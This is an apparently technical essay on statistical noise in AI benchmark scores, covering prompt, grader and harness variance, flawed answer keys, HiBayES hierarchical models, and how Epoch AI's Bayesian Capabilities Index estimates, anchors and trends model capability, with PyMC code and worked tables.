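Messing (2026) measured several components of score noise at once in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using four prompts and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. Messing then used a random-effects regression to divide the variance of the average score among its sources.

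Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance, and differences in which questions were hard for each model accounted for another 10.5%. The choice of models accounted for 6.7% and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Prediction noise was almost zero because each question had 288 answers. The prompt share is also low partly because Messing averaged over four prompts. With one prompt, it would be about 10%.

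A fifth prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%, so one formatting mistake can add more noise than every other source.

Messing also cites *Brittlebench* (2026), which found that rewording accounts for nearly half of the variance in performance. The two results are compatible because *Brittlebench* analyses single answers. If a rewording makes some questions harder and others easier, its effects largely cancel in an average over 200 questions. An effect remains only if the rewording moves most answers in the same direction.

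Some benchmarks use another AI model as the grader. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between graders about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Across the safety and political-ideology tests, the ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% too small. In simulations with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, more data made the problem worse because the 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt narrowed around the wrong value. With 2,000 comparisons, those intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time.

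Agents carry out tasks in many steps, using a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and decides when it stops. The harness adds error to their benchmark scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no such effect when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 400 spreadsheet tasks with three harnesses. The average scores differed by at most half a point, and changing the harness altered about as many individual results as rerunning the same one did. The effect evidently depends on the model, the harness and the task, so there is no standard correction.

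Messing estimated the harness effect for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six harnesses. The advantage a harness gave a particular model had an SD of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation across tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

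If a 200-task benchmark had the same harness SD, a score of 80% would have a total SD of √(2.8² + 3.5²), or 4.5 points. With 2,000 tasks, the total SD would still be 3.6 points.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of rankings, which has the same form as the reliability ratio λ:

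reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MH²/n_H + σ_e²/(n_T·n_H)).

Here σ_M² is the variance of true ability between models, σ_MT² is the variance from models doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks, σ_MH² is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are n_T and n_H. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leaves the third unchanged. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

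### Wrong answer keys

If a share *k* of the questions have a wrong answer key, and the model never gives the keyed answer to those questions, its expected score is (1 − *k*) times its true accuracy. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. If the model were marked wrong on all of those questions, a true accuracy of 85.6% would appear as 80%, and a perfect model would score 93.5%.

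On the percentage scale, this reduces every gain by only 6.5%. The bias is larger on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which analysts often use because percentages flatten near 100%. If true accuracy rises from 85.6% to 99%, the score rises from 80% to 92.6%, and the measured gain in log-odds is only 40% of the true gain. Progress would appear to slow near the top of the benchmark because of errors in its answer key.

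Other benchmarks may have more flaws than MMLU. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, with rates from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. Some of these may be false alarms, since an automated audit can flag sound tasks. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used a different method, experts confirmed at most 84% of the flagged questions as flawed. Repairing a benchmark also makes its scores harder to compare over time. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench changed 28 of its 89 tasks, so part of any difference from earlier scores may come from the repairs.

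| Source of error | Effect of more runs | Effect of more questions | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness in answers | Reduce it | Reduce it | |
| Choice of questions | None | Reduce it | Compare models on the same questions |
| Questions with a shared source | None | Reduce it only if they come from new sources | |
| Prompt wording | None | Reduce only effects specific to single questions | Average over several prompts |
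| Grader or harness | None | Leave a floor | Average over several graders or harnesses |
| Wrong answer keys | None | None if the new questions have as many errors | Correct the keys |

### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It is a Python package for hierarchical Bayesian regressions, and it uses NumPyro to sample from them. One of its examples compares two models on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. In simplified notation, the regression is

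correct ~ Binomial(n, p), with logit(p) = s

s ~ normal(d, σ_s)

d ~ normal(m, σ_d)

m ~ normal(μ, σ_m).

The logit is the log-odds, *s* is a model's level on one benchmark, *d* is its level in a domain such as coding, and *m* is its overall level. Each level sets the population distribution for the one below it, as release date did for true compute in the Stan program. A result on one coding benchmark therefore also informs the estimate for the other coding benchmark. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

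Partial pooling changes an estimate most when the sample is small. Suppose a model gets 12 of 15 questions right on one benchmark, while its scores on similar benchmarks centre on 60% with an SD of 0.5 in log-odds. The precision-weighted average used earlier for compute readings lowers the estimate from 80% to about 68%. With 1,200 correct answers out of 1,500, the estimate would be 79.7%.

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues note that these intervals are wider than conventional error bars, which they consider overconfident. But their conventional bars show one standard error, while the HiBayES intervals cover 95%. Pooling has little effect with so many questions, so ordinary 95% binomial intervals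 would be almost the same (44% to 50% and 83% to 85%). The intervals they report for comparing two models also match the binomial ones.

The overall score does change. Pooling all the questions gives 78% because most of them test reasoning, whereas HiBayES puts the overall level midway between the two domains. A simple average of the two domain percentages would also lower the score, to about 66%. The difference comes from weighting the domains equally, which is a choice about what the overall score should mean.

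Luettgau and colleagues also recommend the framework for samples of fewer than 20, but they do not test how often its intervals contain the true value in such samples. The choice of prior matters a great deal when samples are that small. The prior in the first example implies that domains typically differ from their mean by about 0.1 in log-odds or less, roughly 2 percentage points, yet coding and reasoning differed by 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior there, but with 15 questions in each domain, the prior would have pulled both estimates most of the way to a common mean.

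HiBayES has a clearer advantage in the third example, which covers 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. The models usually succeeded on all their attempts at a task or failed on all of them. At a score of 50%, treating 1,650 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points. If every task were all-or-nothing, there would be only 165 independent results, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. HiBayES uses a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own chance of success and predicted the data better than the plain binomial version.

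### Accuracy or ability

The size of the measurement error depends on what the score is meant to measure. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the test's own questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). In the running example, the error's SD is 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. Among 22 models, NIST found pairs that might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

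A claim about mathematical ability goes further, because it covers problems unlike those on the test. It needs a theory of how ability produces answers, and Jo and Wilson compare several from psychology. Classical test theory treats each answer as a true score plus random noise and counts every question equally. Item response theory gives the chance of a correct answer to question *i* as

logit(pᵢ) = aᵢθ − bᵢ,

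where θ is ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Two models with the same accuracy can then have different abilities if they miss different questions. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, one Qwen model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions.

The two theories also differ on which scores are noisy. If all 200 questions are equally difficult and aᵢ is 1, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 95% lowers the SD of the score from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points. On the ability scale, the SD rises from 0.18 to 0.32, because when accuracy is near 100%, a few lucky answers correspond to a large difference in ability.

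Neither theory can remove a constant effect of the test conditions. Jo and Wilson add separate terms for phrasing, settings and context, and point out that ability can be identified only if the phrasing effects average to zero. Benchmarks rarely meet that condition, because each question usually has only one phrasing and the same people write all the questions. Leaked questions also raise scores without raising ability. Combining many benchmarks still requires a theory of what they have in common.

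The choice of true value can change which models rank highest. When Hardy and colleagues replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's average with an estimate of general ability, the overall ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

### Scores from many benchmarks and laboratories

As with compute, an analyst can fit a simple trend with scores as the outcome without knowing the measurement SD. Underestimating the SD causes errors when the analyst uses it to weight scores or correct a slope. For example, if two agent benchmarks with 200 and 10,000 tasks both have scores of 80%, weights based on task counts give the larger one 50 times the influence. After adding a harness SD of 3.5 points, the larger one should get only 1.6 times the weight.

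Suppose instead that the score is a predictor and the true scores have an SD of 5 points. If the analyst corrects for sampling error of 2.8 points but not for error from the harness, the corrected slope is still a third too small.

Errors shared within a laboratory are worse because they don't average out. If a company tests ten models with its own harness, and the harness shifts all their scores by the same amount, the average of the ten has an SD of 3.6 points instead of 0.9. The shared-error parameter `delta` from the Stan program can represent this shift, with one value per company. If the company improves its harness over time, the error drifts upward. A harness change like the one that raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4% would add nearly 5 points a year to a two-year trend. That increase counts as real progress in a trend for complete systems but as bias in a trend for the underlying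 models.

Benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how quickly scores on them rise. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, the submitter for 9%, and the model's architecture for 4%. Much of the variance across entries is real, so these shares don't estimate the noise in a single score. But because the benchmark accounts for so much of the variance, a trend that mixes benchmarks needs a separate level for each, so that the arrival of a harder test doesn't look like a decline in ability.

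Separate levels may not be enough, because the slope can vary too. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in a model's size. The variance of that slope across benchmarks, submitters and other groups was almost as large as the square of its average. An interval for a common slope has to account for this variation, and adding more questions to the same benchmarks would not reduce it.

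## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a Bayesian measurement model

The ECI estimates a level and a slope for each benchmark, along with the capability of every AI model in the data. Capability is the true value, and benchmark scores are the readings. Unlike a compute reading, a score is in different units from the true value, so the ECI also has to estimate the conversion from the same scores.

### Capability minus difficulty

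Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score μ of an AI model on a benchmark as

logit(μ) = α·(C − D).

*C* is the AI model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The equation applies the item response formula for single questions to a whole benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

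The slope depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, and scores rise steeply. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
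| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. The logits of 20% and 80% are −ln 4 and ln 4, so the two scores are 2·ln 4/α, or 2.77/α, apart on the capability scale.

A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only near its own difficulty. Between ECI 140 and 150, the expected ARC-AGI score rises by 47 percentage points and the WeirdML score by 20. Between 165 and 170, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 98% to 99%, while the WeirdML score rises by five points.

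### The original fit

The ECI grew out of the Rosetta Stone framework, which Ho and colleagues also used to estimate algorithmic progress. They had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between actual and expected scores plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

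Scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch later set these two models at 130 and 150, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points.

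The error bars in their main chart show how far a capability or difficulty could move before the fitting error rose by 5%. They aren't confidence intervals, because that threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. In ordinary least squares with 1,324 scores and about 250 free parameters, moving one parameter by one standard error and refitting the others raises the sum of squares by about 0.1%. By that standard, a 5% rise would correspond to roughly seven standard errors. The bars are still useful for comparing how precisely the scores determine different models' capabilities.

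Epoch AI used the bootstrap, with 500 samples, to compute intervals for the published index. Some of the intervals from September 2026 are very lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, had an ECI of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, probably because one or two scores had a large influence on its estimate. The bootstrap measures uncertainty poorly in such cases because it can only redraw from the few scores that exist.

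Least squares also gives every score the same weight, however noisy the benchmark.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch announced a new method on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* list. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that its advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. The core of the method can be written as a short PyMC program. For each score, `m` identifies the AI model and `b` the benchmark.

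```python
with pm.Model():
    tau_a = pm.LogNormal("tau_a", np.log(0.5), 0.5)
    s_med = pm.LogNormal("s_med", np.log(0.1), 0.5)
    tau_s = pm.LogNormal("tau_s", np.log(0.5), 0.5)

    C = pm.Uniform("C", -50, 50, shape=n_models)
    D = pm.ZeroSumNormal("D", sigma=25, shape=n_bench)
    log_a = pm.ZeroSumNormal("log_a", sigma=tau_a, shape=n_bench)
    s = pm.Truncated("s",
        pm.LogNormal.dist(pm.math.log(s_med), tau_s),
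        upper=0.5, shape=n_bench)

    mu = pm.math.sigmoid(pm.math.exp(log_a[b]) * (C[m] - D[b]))
    phi = 1 / (4 * s[b]**2) - 1
    pm.Beta("score", mu * phi, (1 - mu) * phi, observed=score)
    draws = pm.sample(target_accept=0.95)
```

Difficulties sum to zero and slopes have a geometric mean of 1, which fixes the raw scale without using any one benchmark as the reference. Epoch AI gives difficulties a flat prior from −50 to 50, which the program replaces with a wide normal prior. Both priors are almost uninformative, because the score on a typical benchmark rises from 20% to 80% as capability increases by 2.8 raw units.

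Hierarchical priors partially pool the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels. At the central value of `tau_a`, 90% of slopes lie within a factor of 2.3 of the typical slope, so the top of that range is about 5.3 times the bottom. ARC-AGI's slope is 2.6 times WeirdML's, well within that spread.

The model assigns no such population distribution to capabilities. Epoch says it makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or compute. The estimates therefore aren't pulled towards a trend or towards each other, and a published ECI behaves much like a measurement with classical error. An analyst can use it as the outcome in a trend regression if its errors don't drift, but needs to make the usual correction for attenuation when using it as a predictor.

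### How noisy a benchmark is

The beta distribution in the last lines covers values between 0 and 1. Epoch's version gives a score the standard deviation

2s·√(μ(1 − μ)),

where *s* is the benchmark's noise level, its measurement SD at an expected score of 50%. The noise shrinks towards either end, just as it does for a percentage of independent questions. In fact, the formula equals the usual √(μ(1 − μ)/n) with *n* = 1/(4s²). A noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch's prior, is therefore what a test of only 25 questions would have.

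Random sampling of questions would produce a noise level of 0.1 on a benchmark with about 25 questions, but most benchmarks have far more. With 200 questions, it would produce a noise level of 0.035, which accounts for only an eighth of the variance at 0.1. The rest would have to come from harness and prompt effects and from errors in the formula itself.

Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), converts it to ECI points. At an expected score of 50% and a noise level of 0.1, a single score has a measurement SD of 5.0 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 1.9 points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. At an expected score of 90%, the SDs rise to about 8.3 and 3.2 points.

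Epoch also adjusts the scores before the fit. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which described 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models before the change of method, explains that Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero. If a benchmark has a known share of wrong answer keys, Epoch also rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score is 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3. Dividing the scores by the remaining 57% removes the bias but multiplies the noise by 1.75. Giving each benchmark its own noise level can account for this increase.

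The beta noise can't account for guessing as well. On a 200-question test with four options, luck alone gives the rescaled scores of a model at chance level an SD of about 4 points, but the beta noise shrinks to zero there. With a noise level of 0.1 and an expected score of 1%, the formula gives an SD of only 2 points. Lucky guesses can therefore inflate the estimated ability of weak models.

When a model has results at several settings, such as different levels of thinking effort, Epoch uses the highest score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the most the model can do, but it also favors scores that are too high by chance. If three settings are equally good and run-to-run noise is 2 percentage points, the highest score is 1.7 points too high on average. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, that adds almost one ECI point near the middle of the range. Models tested at many settings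 therefore have an advantage over models tested once.

Missing scores can also introduce bias. Developers reported the results for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that they may have published only the flattering ones. Epoch's own evaluations and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because their results are published whatever the outcome. Tuning models to the benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of it. Open models would then share an error that makes the gap between them and closed models look too small.

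### Scores near 0% and 100%

Epoch now includes an AI model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. Previously, any four scores were enough. By the conversion above, a score at either limit provides 36% as much information as a score at 50%, and a score closer to 0% or 100% provides even less. Four scores at 50% on benchmarks with WeirdML's slope and a noise level of 0.1 give a 90% interval about 8 points wide, even if the benchmarks' parameters are known exactly. If all four scores were at 90% instead, the interval would be about 14 points wide.

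Models that qualify keep all their scores, including the extreme ones. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9%. Within two weeks of the announcement, Tim H (2026) objected to this clipping in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The sensitivity comes from the logarithms in the beta likelihood. The evidence from a high score depends on the log of its distance from 100%, so 99.9% and 99.99% count as very different. Suppose a model's other scores give it an ECI with an uncertainty of 1.5 points and an expected score of 90% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1. The model then answers every question correctly.

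| Epoch replaces 100% with | Rise in the most probable ECI |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.4 points |
| 99.9% | 2.5 points |
| 99.99% | 3.3 points |

On a 200-question benchmark, 99% and 100% differ by two questions. Under Epoch's rule, those two questions are worth 1.1 ECI points in the example, more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in September. A likelihood for counts of correct answers, such as the beta-binomial distribution in HiBayES, works with a perfect score without clipping and accounts for the number of questions. It would not suit benchmarks that award partial credit or measure something other than correct answers.

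### Sampling

PyMC runs the sampler in four chains, which are separate runs from different starting points. The estimates of capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. For instance, if a benchmark is harder than estimated, the models tested on it must be more capable. With PyMC's default settings, the sampler explores combinations of these values slowly and needs about 12,000 draws per chain.

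Epoch AI therefore begins with a pilot run of 1,000 tuning steps and 1,000 draws in each chain, and uses it to estimate the correlations. The main run takes them into account and needs only 500 tuning steps and 1,000 draws. Epoch accepts a fit only if it meets three standards:

- No divergences, which are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation broke down.
- Draws worth at least 400 independent ones for every parameter.
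- An R̂ of at most 1.01. This statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and is close to 1 when they agree.

If a fit fails, Epoch reruns it with up to 16,000 draws per chain, and finally with the default settings and up to 32,000.

These checks concern the computation. A fit can pass all of them and still be based on a wrong formula.

### Two AI models with no uncertainty

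After sampling, Epoch converts every posterior draw from the raw scale to ECI points:

ECI = 130 + 20·(C − C_A)/(C_B − C_A).

C_A is the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that draw, and C_B is that of GPT-5. The formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 in every draw, so neither has an interval. Their raw capabilities are as uncertain as other models', but the formula moves that uncertainty into the other models' intervals.

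Suppose the raw errors of all models are independent and have an SD of *s* when expressed in ECI points. For a model a fraction *p* of the way from the first anchor to the second, the SD of its ECI is about

s·√(1 + (1 − p)² + p²).

At 140, halfway between the anchors, this is 1.2s. It is 2.0s at 162, 2.7s at 174, and 3.3s at 96. The published intervals show a similar pattern, although weak early models also have less informative scores. In September, GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6 and was close to an anchor, had a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. The interval was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, and 17.8 points wide for Meta's LLaMA-7B, at 96.0.

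Two models far from the anchors share most of this added error, and the shared part cancels when one ECI is subtracted from the other. Claude Fable 5 was 0.77 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. If their errors were independent, the probability that Fable 5 was more capable would be about 61%. In the simple example, half of each model's SD at 162 comes from its own scores, which would raise the probability to about 72%. The exact probability is the share of posterior draws in which Fable 5 has the higher ECI. Álvarez and Barry mention this kind of direct comparison, and checking whether the intervals overlap can't replace it. In principle, an analyst could also compare the two models within each bootstrap sample.

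An error in the distance between the anchors stretches or compresses the whole scale. If the scores exaggerate GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10%, every other gap comes out about 9% too small, including any growth in ECI points per year. Scores also change when new data arrive, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, and they may change if Epoch AI chooses new anchors.

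### Intervals and rankings after the change

The new likelihood should change intervals most for models with few scores, whose old intervals were the least reliable. The fit now estimates each benchmark's noise level from all the models tested on it, so it no longer has to estimate a model's noise from that model's few scores alone. The new inclusion rule also removes some of the models with the widest intervals. The intervals of well-tested models may get wider or narrower, depending on how noisy their benchmarks are.

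The Bayesian method can change rankings because it gives noisy benchmarks less influence and perfect scores more. The leaders did change, but mainly because of new AI models. A week after the announcement, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174. Epoch AI noted that by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Neither was in the September data, so their positions don't show how the method affects rankings. Measuring that effect would require applying both the old and new methods to the same scores.

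### Four axes instead of one

A single number cannot show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that their fit predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R² was 0.81. But the errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Burnham had found a second dimension in nearly the same data and named it "Claudiness", for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

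Epoch partly addresses this with separate indices for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with a general ECI of 160. According to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Claude models systematically overperformed at software engineering on these indices.

A more ambitious PyMC model, from August 2026, replaces the single capability with four abilities for each test-taker. In simplified form, apart from an allowance for guessing,

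logit(μ) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d.

The θs are the abilities, the *a*s are positive weights that differ between benchmarks, and *d* is the difficulty. The analysis also includes human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking of benchmarks by difficulty can fit both groups.

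The researchers labelled the fitted axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. In predicting held-out scores, the multi-axis model beat a one-axis version by about 1,000 points of log-likelihood, with a standard error of 33. This is decisive evidence against one axis for humans and AI together, but much weaker evidence against the ECI, which ranks only AI models, because the one-axis version in this test also had to fit the humans and the puzzles that people find easy.

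The four axes were much harder to estimate. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. The scale also has 20 arbitrary numbers, compared with two for a single axis, because any reversible mixing of the four axes leaves the predictions unchanged if the weights compensate. Requiring positive weights rules out many of these mixtures.

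Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed after the researchers added a strict ordering of the human groups, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. All ten runs found the same axes once the researchers also added a mild expectation that each release in a family of AI models improves on the last, and improves more when more time has passed.

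Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which fitted the scores equally well. It placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and moved 18 older or smaller AI models. Forecasts of when AI would overtake particular human groups shifted by months to years. Chains that disagree this much would fail Epoch's R̂ standard. The researchers based their headline results on the majority solution, but the six-to-four split doesn't mean that this solution has a 60% probability, because the number of chains that end up in each solution depends heavily on where they start.

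The prior expectation of improvement also limits how the ability estimates can be used, because regressing them on release date will partly recover the prior, as happens with compute figures inferred from benchmarks. This matters a great deal on the legacy axis, because no frontier model had been evaluated on the eight benchmarks that define it most purely. The ECI avoids the problem by not using release dates.

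Finally, the predictive intervals were too wide, since observed scores fell near the middle of them too often. A few badly predicted scores could cause this by raising a benchmark's noise level for every model tested on it.

### What the noise term absorbs

When a single axis is wrong, the one-axis fit treats a model's special strengths as noise. If some developers' models are better at coding than their general capability implies, their scores on a coding benchmark scatter further around the curve, and the benchmark's estimated noise level rises. A benchmark that tests an unusual skill also gets a higher noise level and therefore little weight, so the index is weighted towards whatever most of the benchmarks have in common. A different collection of benchmarks would define a somewhat different general capability.

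The larger noise level is about right for a single score, because it covers both luck and specialisation. Combining several scores is a problem because the fit treats their errors as independent, whereas a model that specialises in coding will do better than expected on every coding benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark's noise has an SD of 0.1, made up of independent error with an SD of 0.05 and specialisation with an SD of 0.087. A model takes eight coding benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope and scores about 50% on each. The fit treats all the noise as independent, so it gives the average of the eight scores an SD of 0.1/√8, or 0.035. But the model's specialisation in coding shifts all eight scores together and doesn't average out, so the actual SD is 0.088. The 90% interval therefore extends 1.1 ECI points either side of the estimate when it should extend 2.8. If the eight benchmarks covered four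 unrelated skills, with two benchmarks for each, it should extend 1.5.

Near-duplicate benchmarks cause the same false precision. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their fit, even though the answers would be the same. Giving each benchmark its own noise level doesn't prevent this, because the halves share any error that comes from specialisation. The ECI includes both versions of ARC-AGI and both versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. It also includes time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, so comparing the ECI with METR's results partly compares METR's data with itself.

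The shared-error parameter from the Stan program offers a compromise between one axis and four. In the PyMC program, an analyst could add a term for each combination of developer and field to the logit, with the terms for each developer averaging zero across fields:

```python
mu = pm.math.sigmoid(
    pm.math.exp(log_a[b]) * (C[m] - D[b]) + delta[dev[m], field[b]])
```

Because a developer's models share these terms, results from its well-tested models would inform the estimate for its newest one. A model tested only on coding would get a wider interval, because the fit could not separate out how much of its score came from its developer's strength in coding. But the analyst would have to assign each benchmark to a field, and the adjustment would be wrong for a new model that didn't follow the pattern of its developer's earlier ones.

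## The growth rate of the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters often use the highest ECI scores to judge how fast AI is improving. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to ten record-setting non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6. A model counted as record-setting if it beat all earlier models of its own kind, so OpenAI's GPT-4.5 counts as a record at 137.6 even though the reasoning model o1 had already reached 142.7.

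As with compute, the scores are the outcome variable here, so independent errors in them do not bias the slopes, but shared errors and the selection of high scores can.

### What Epoch's two intervals leave out

Each of Epoch's 500 bootstrap samples of the index gives every model a slightly different ECI. Epoch refitted both lines in every sample. The 90% interval for a growth rate runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 500 slopes.

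The band around each line is a forecast for the next record-setting model. For a date *t*, Epoch in effect picks one of the 500 samples at random and computes

next ECI = a + b·t + s·T,

where *a*, *b* and *s* are the intercept, slope and residual SD in that sample, and *T* is a draw from a Student-t distribution. The band covers the middle 90% of the results.

The scatter of models around the line therefore widens the band but not the interval for the rate. If every benchmark score were exact, all 500 slopes would be identical and the interval would have no width, even though 13 scattered models cannot determine a slope exactly. Leaving the scatter out of the interval does little harm for the ECI, because its record-setting models lie close to their line, but it would be a serious mistake for training compute. Notable models scatter around their compute trend by about 1.8 powers of ten,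 so refits that varied only by the error of a Confident grade, 0.29 powers of ten, would give an interval about a sixth of the proper width.

Resampling adds measurement error to published scores that already contain it, which inflates *s* and widens the band. The band is 6.1 points wide at its narrowest, in June 2025, while an ordinary regression on the published scores gives a 90% prediction interval 4.3 points wide at that date. Much of the difference probably comes from counting the measurement error twice, as happens with draws under a flat prior.

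Both intervals also assume that the trend is straight and that scores mean the same thing throughout the period.

### The reasoning trend recomputed

Each model's measurement SD is the width of its published 90% interval divided by 3.29. The last column below comes from an ordinary least-squares fit to the 13 scores.

| Model | Release | ECI | Measurement SD | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
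| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 0.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 0 (anchor) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
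| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 1.8 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The slope is 14.2 points a year with a standard error of 0.63, and the residual SD is 1.16 points. Because there are so few models, the interval uses the Student-t distribution and runs from 13.1 to 15.3 points a year. Weighting the scores by their precision lowers the slope to 13.3, mainly because o1 lies well above the line early in the period and has the smallest error of any model except the anchor.

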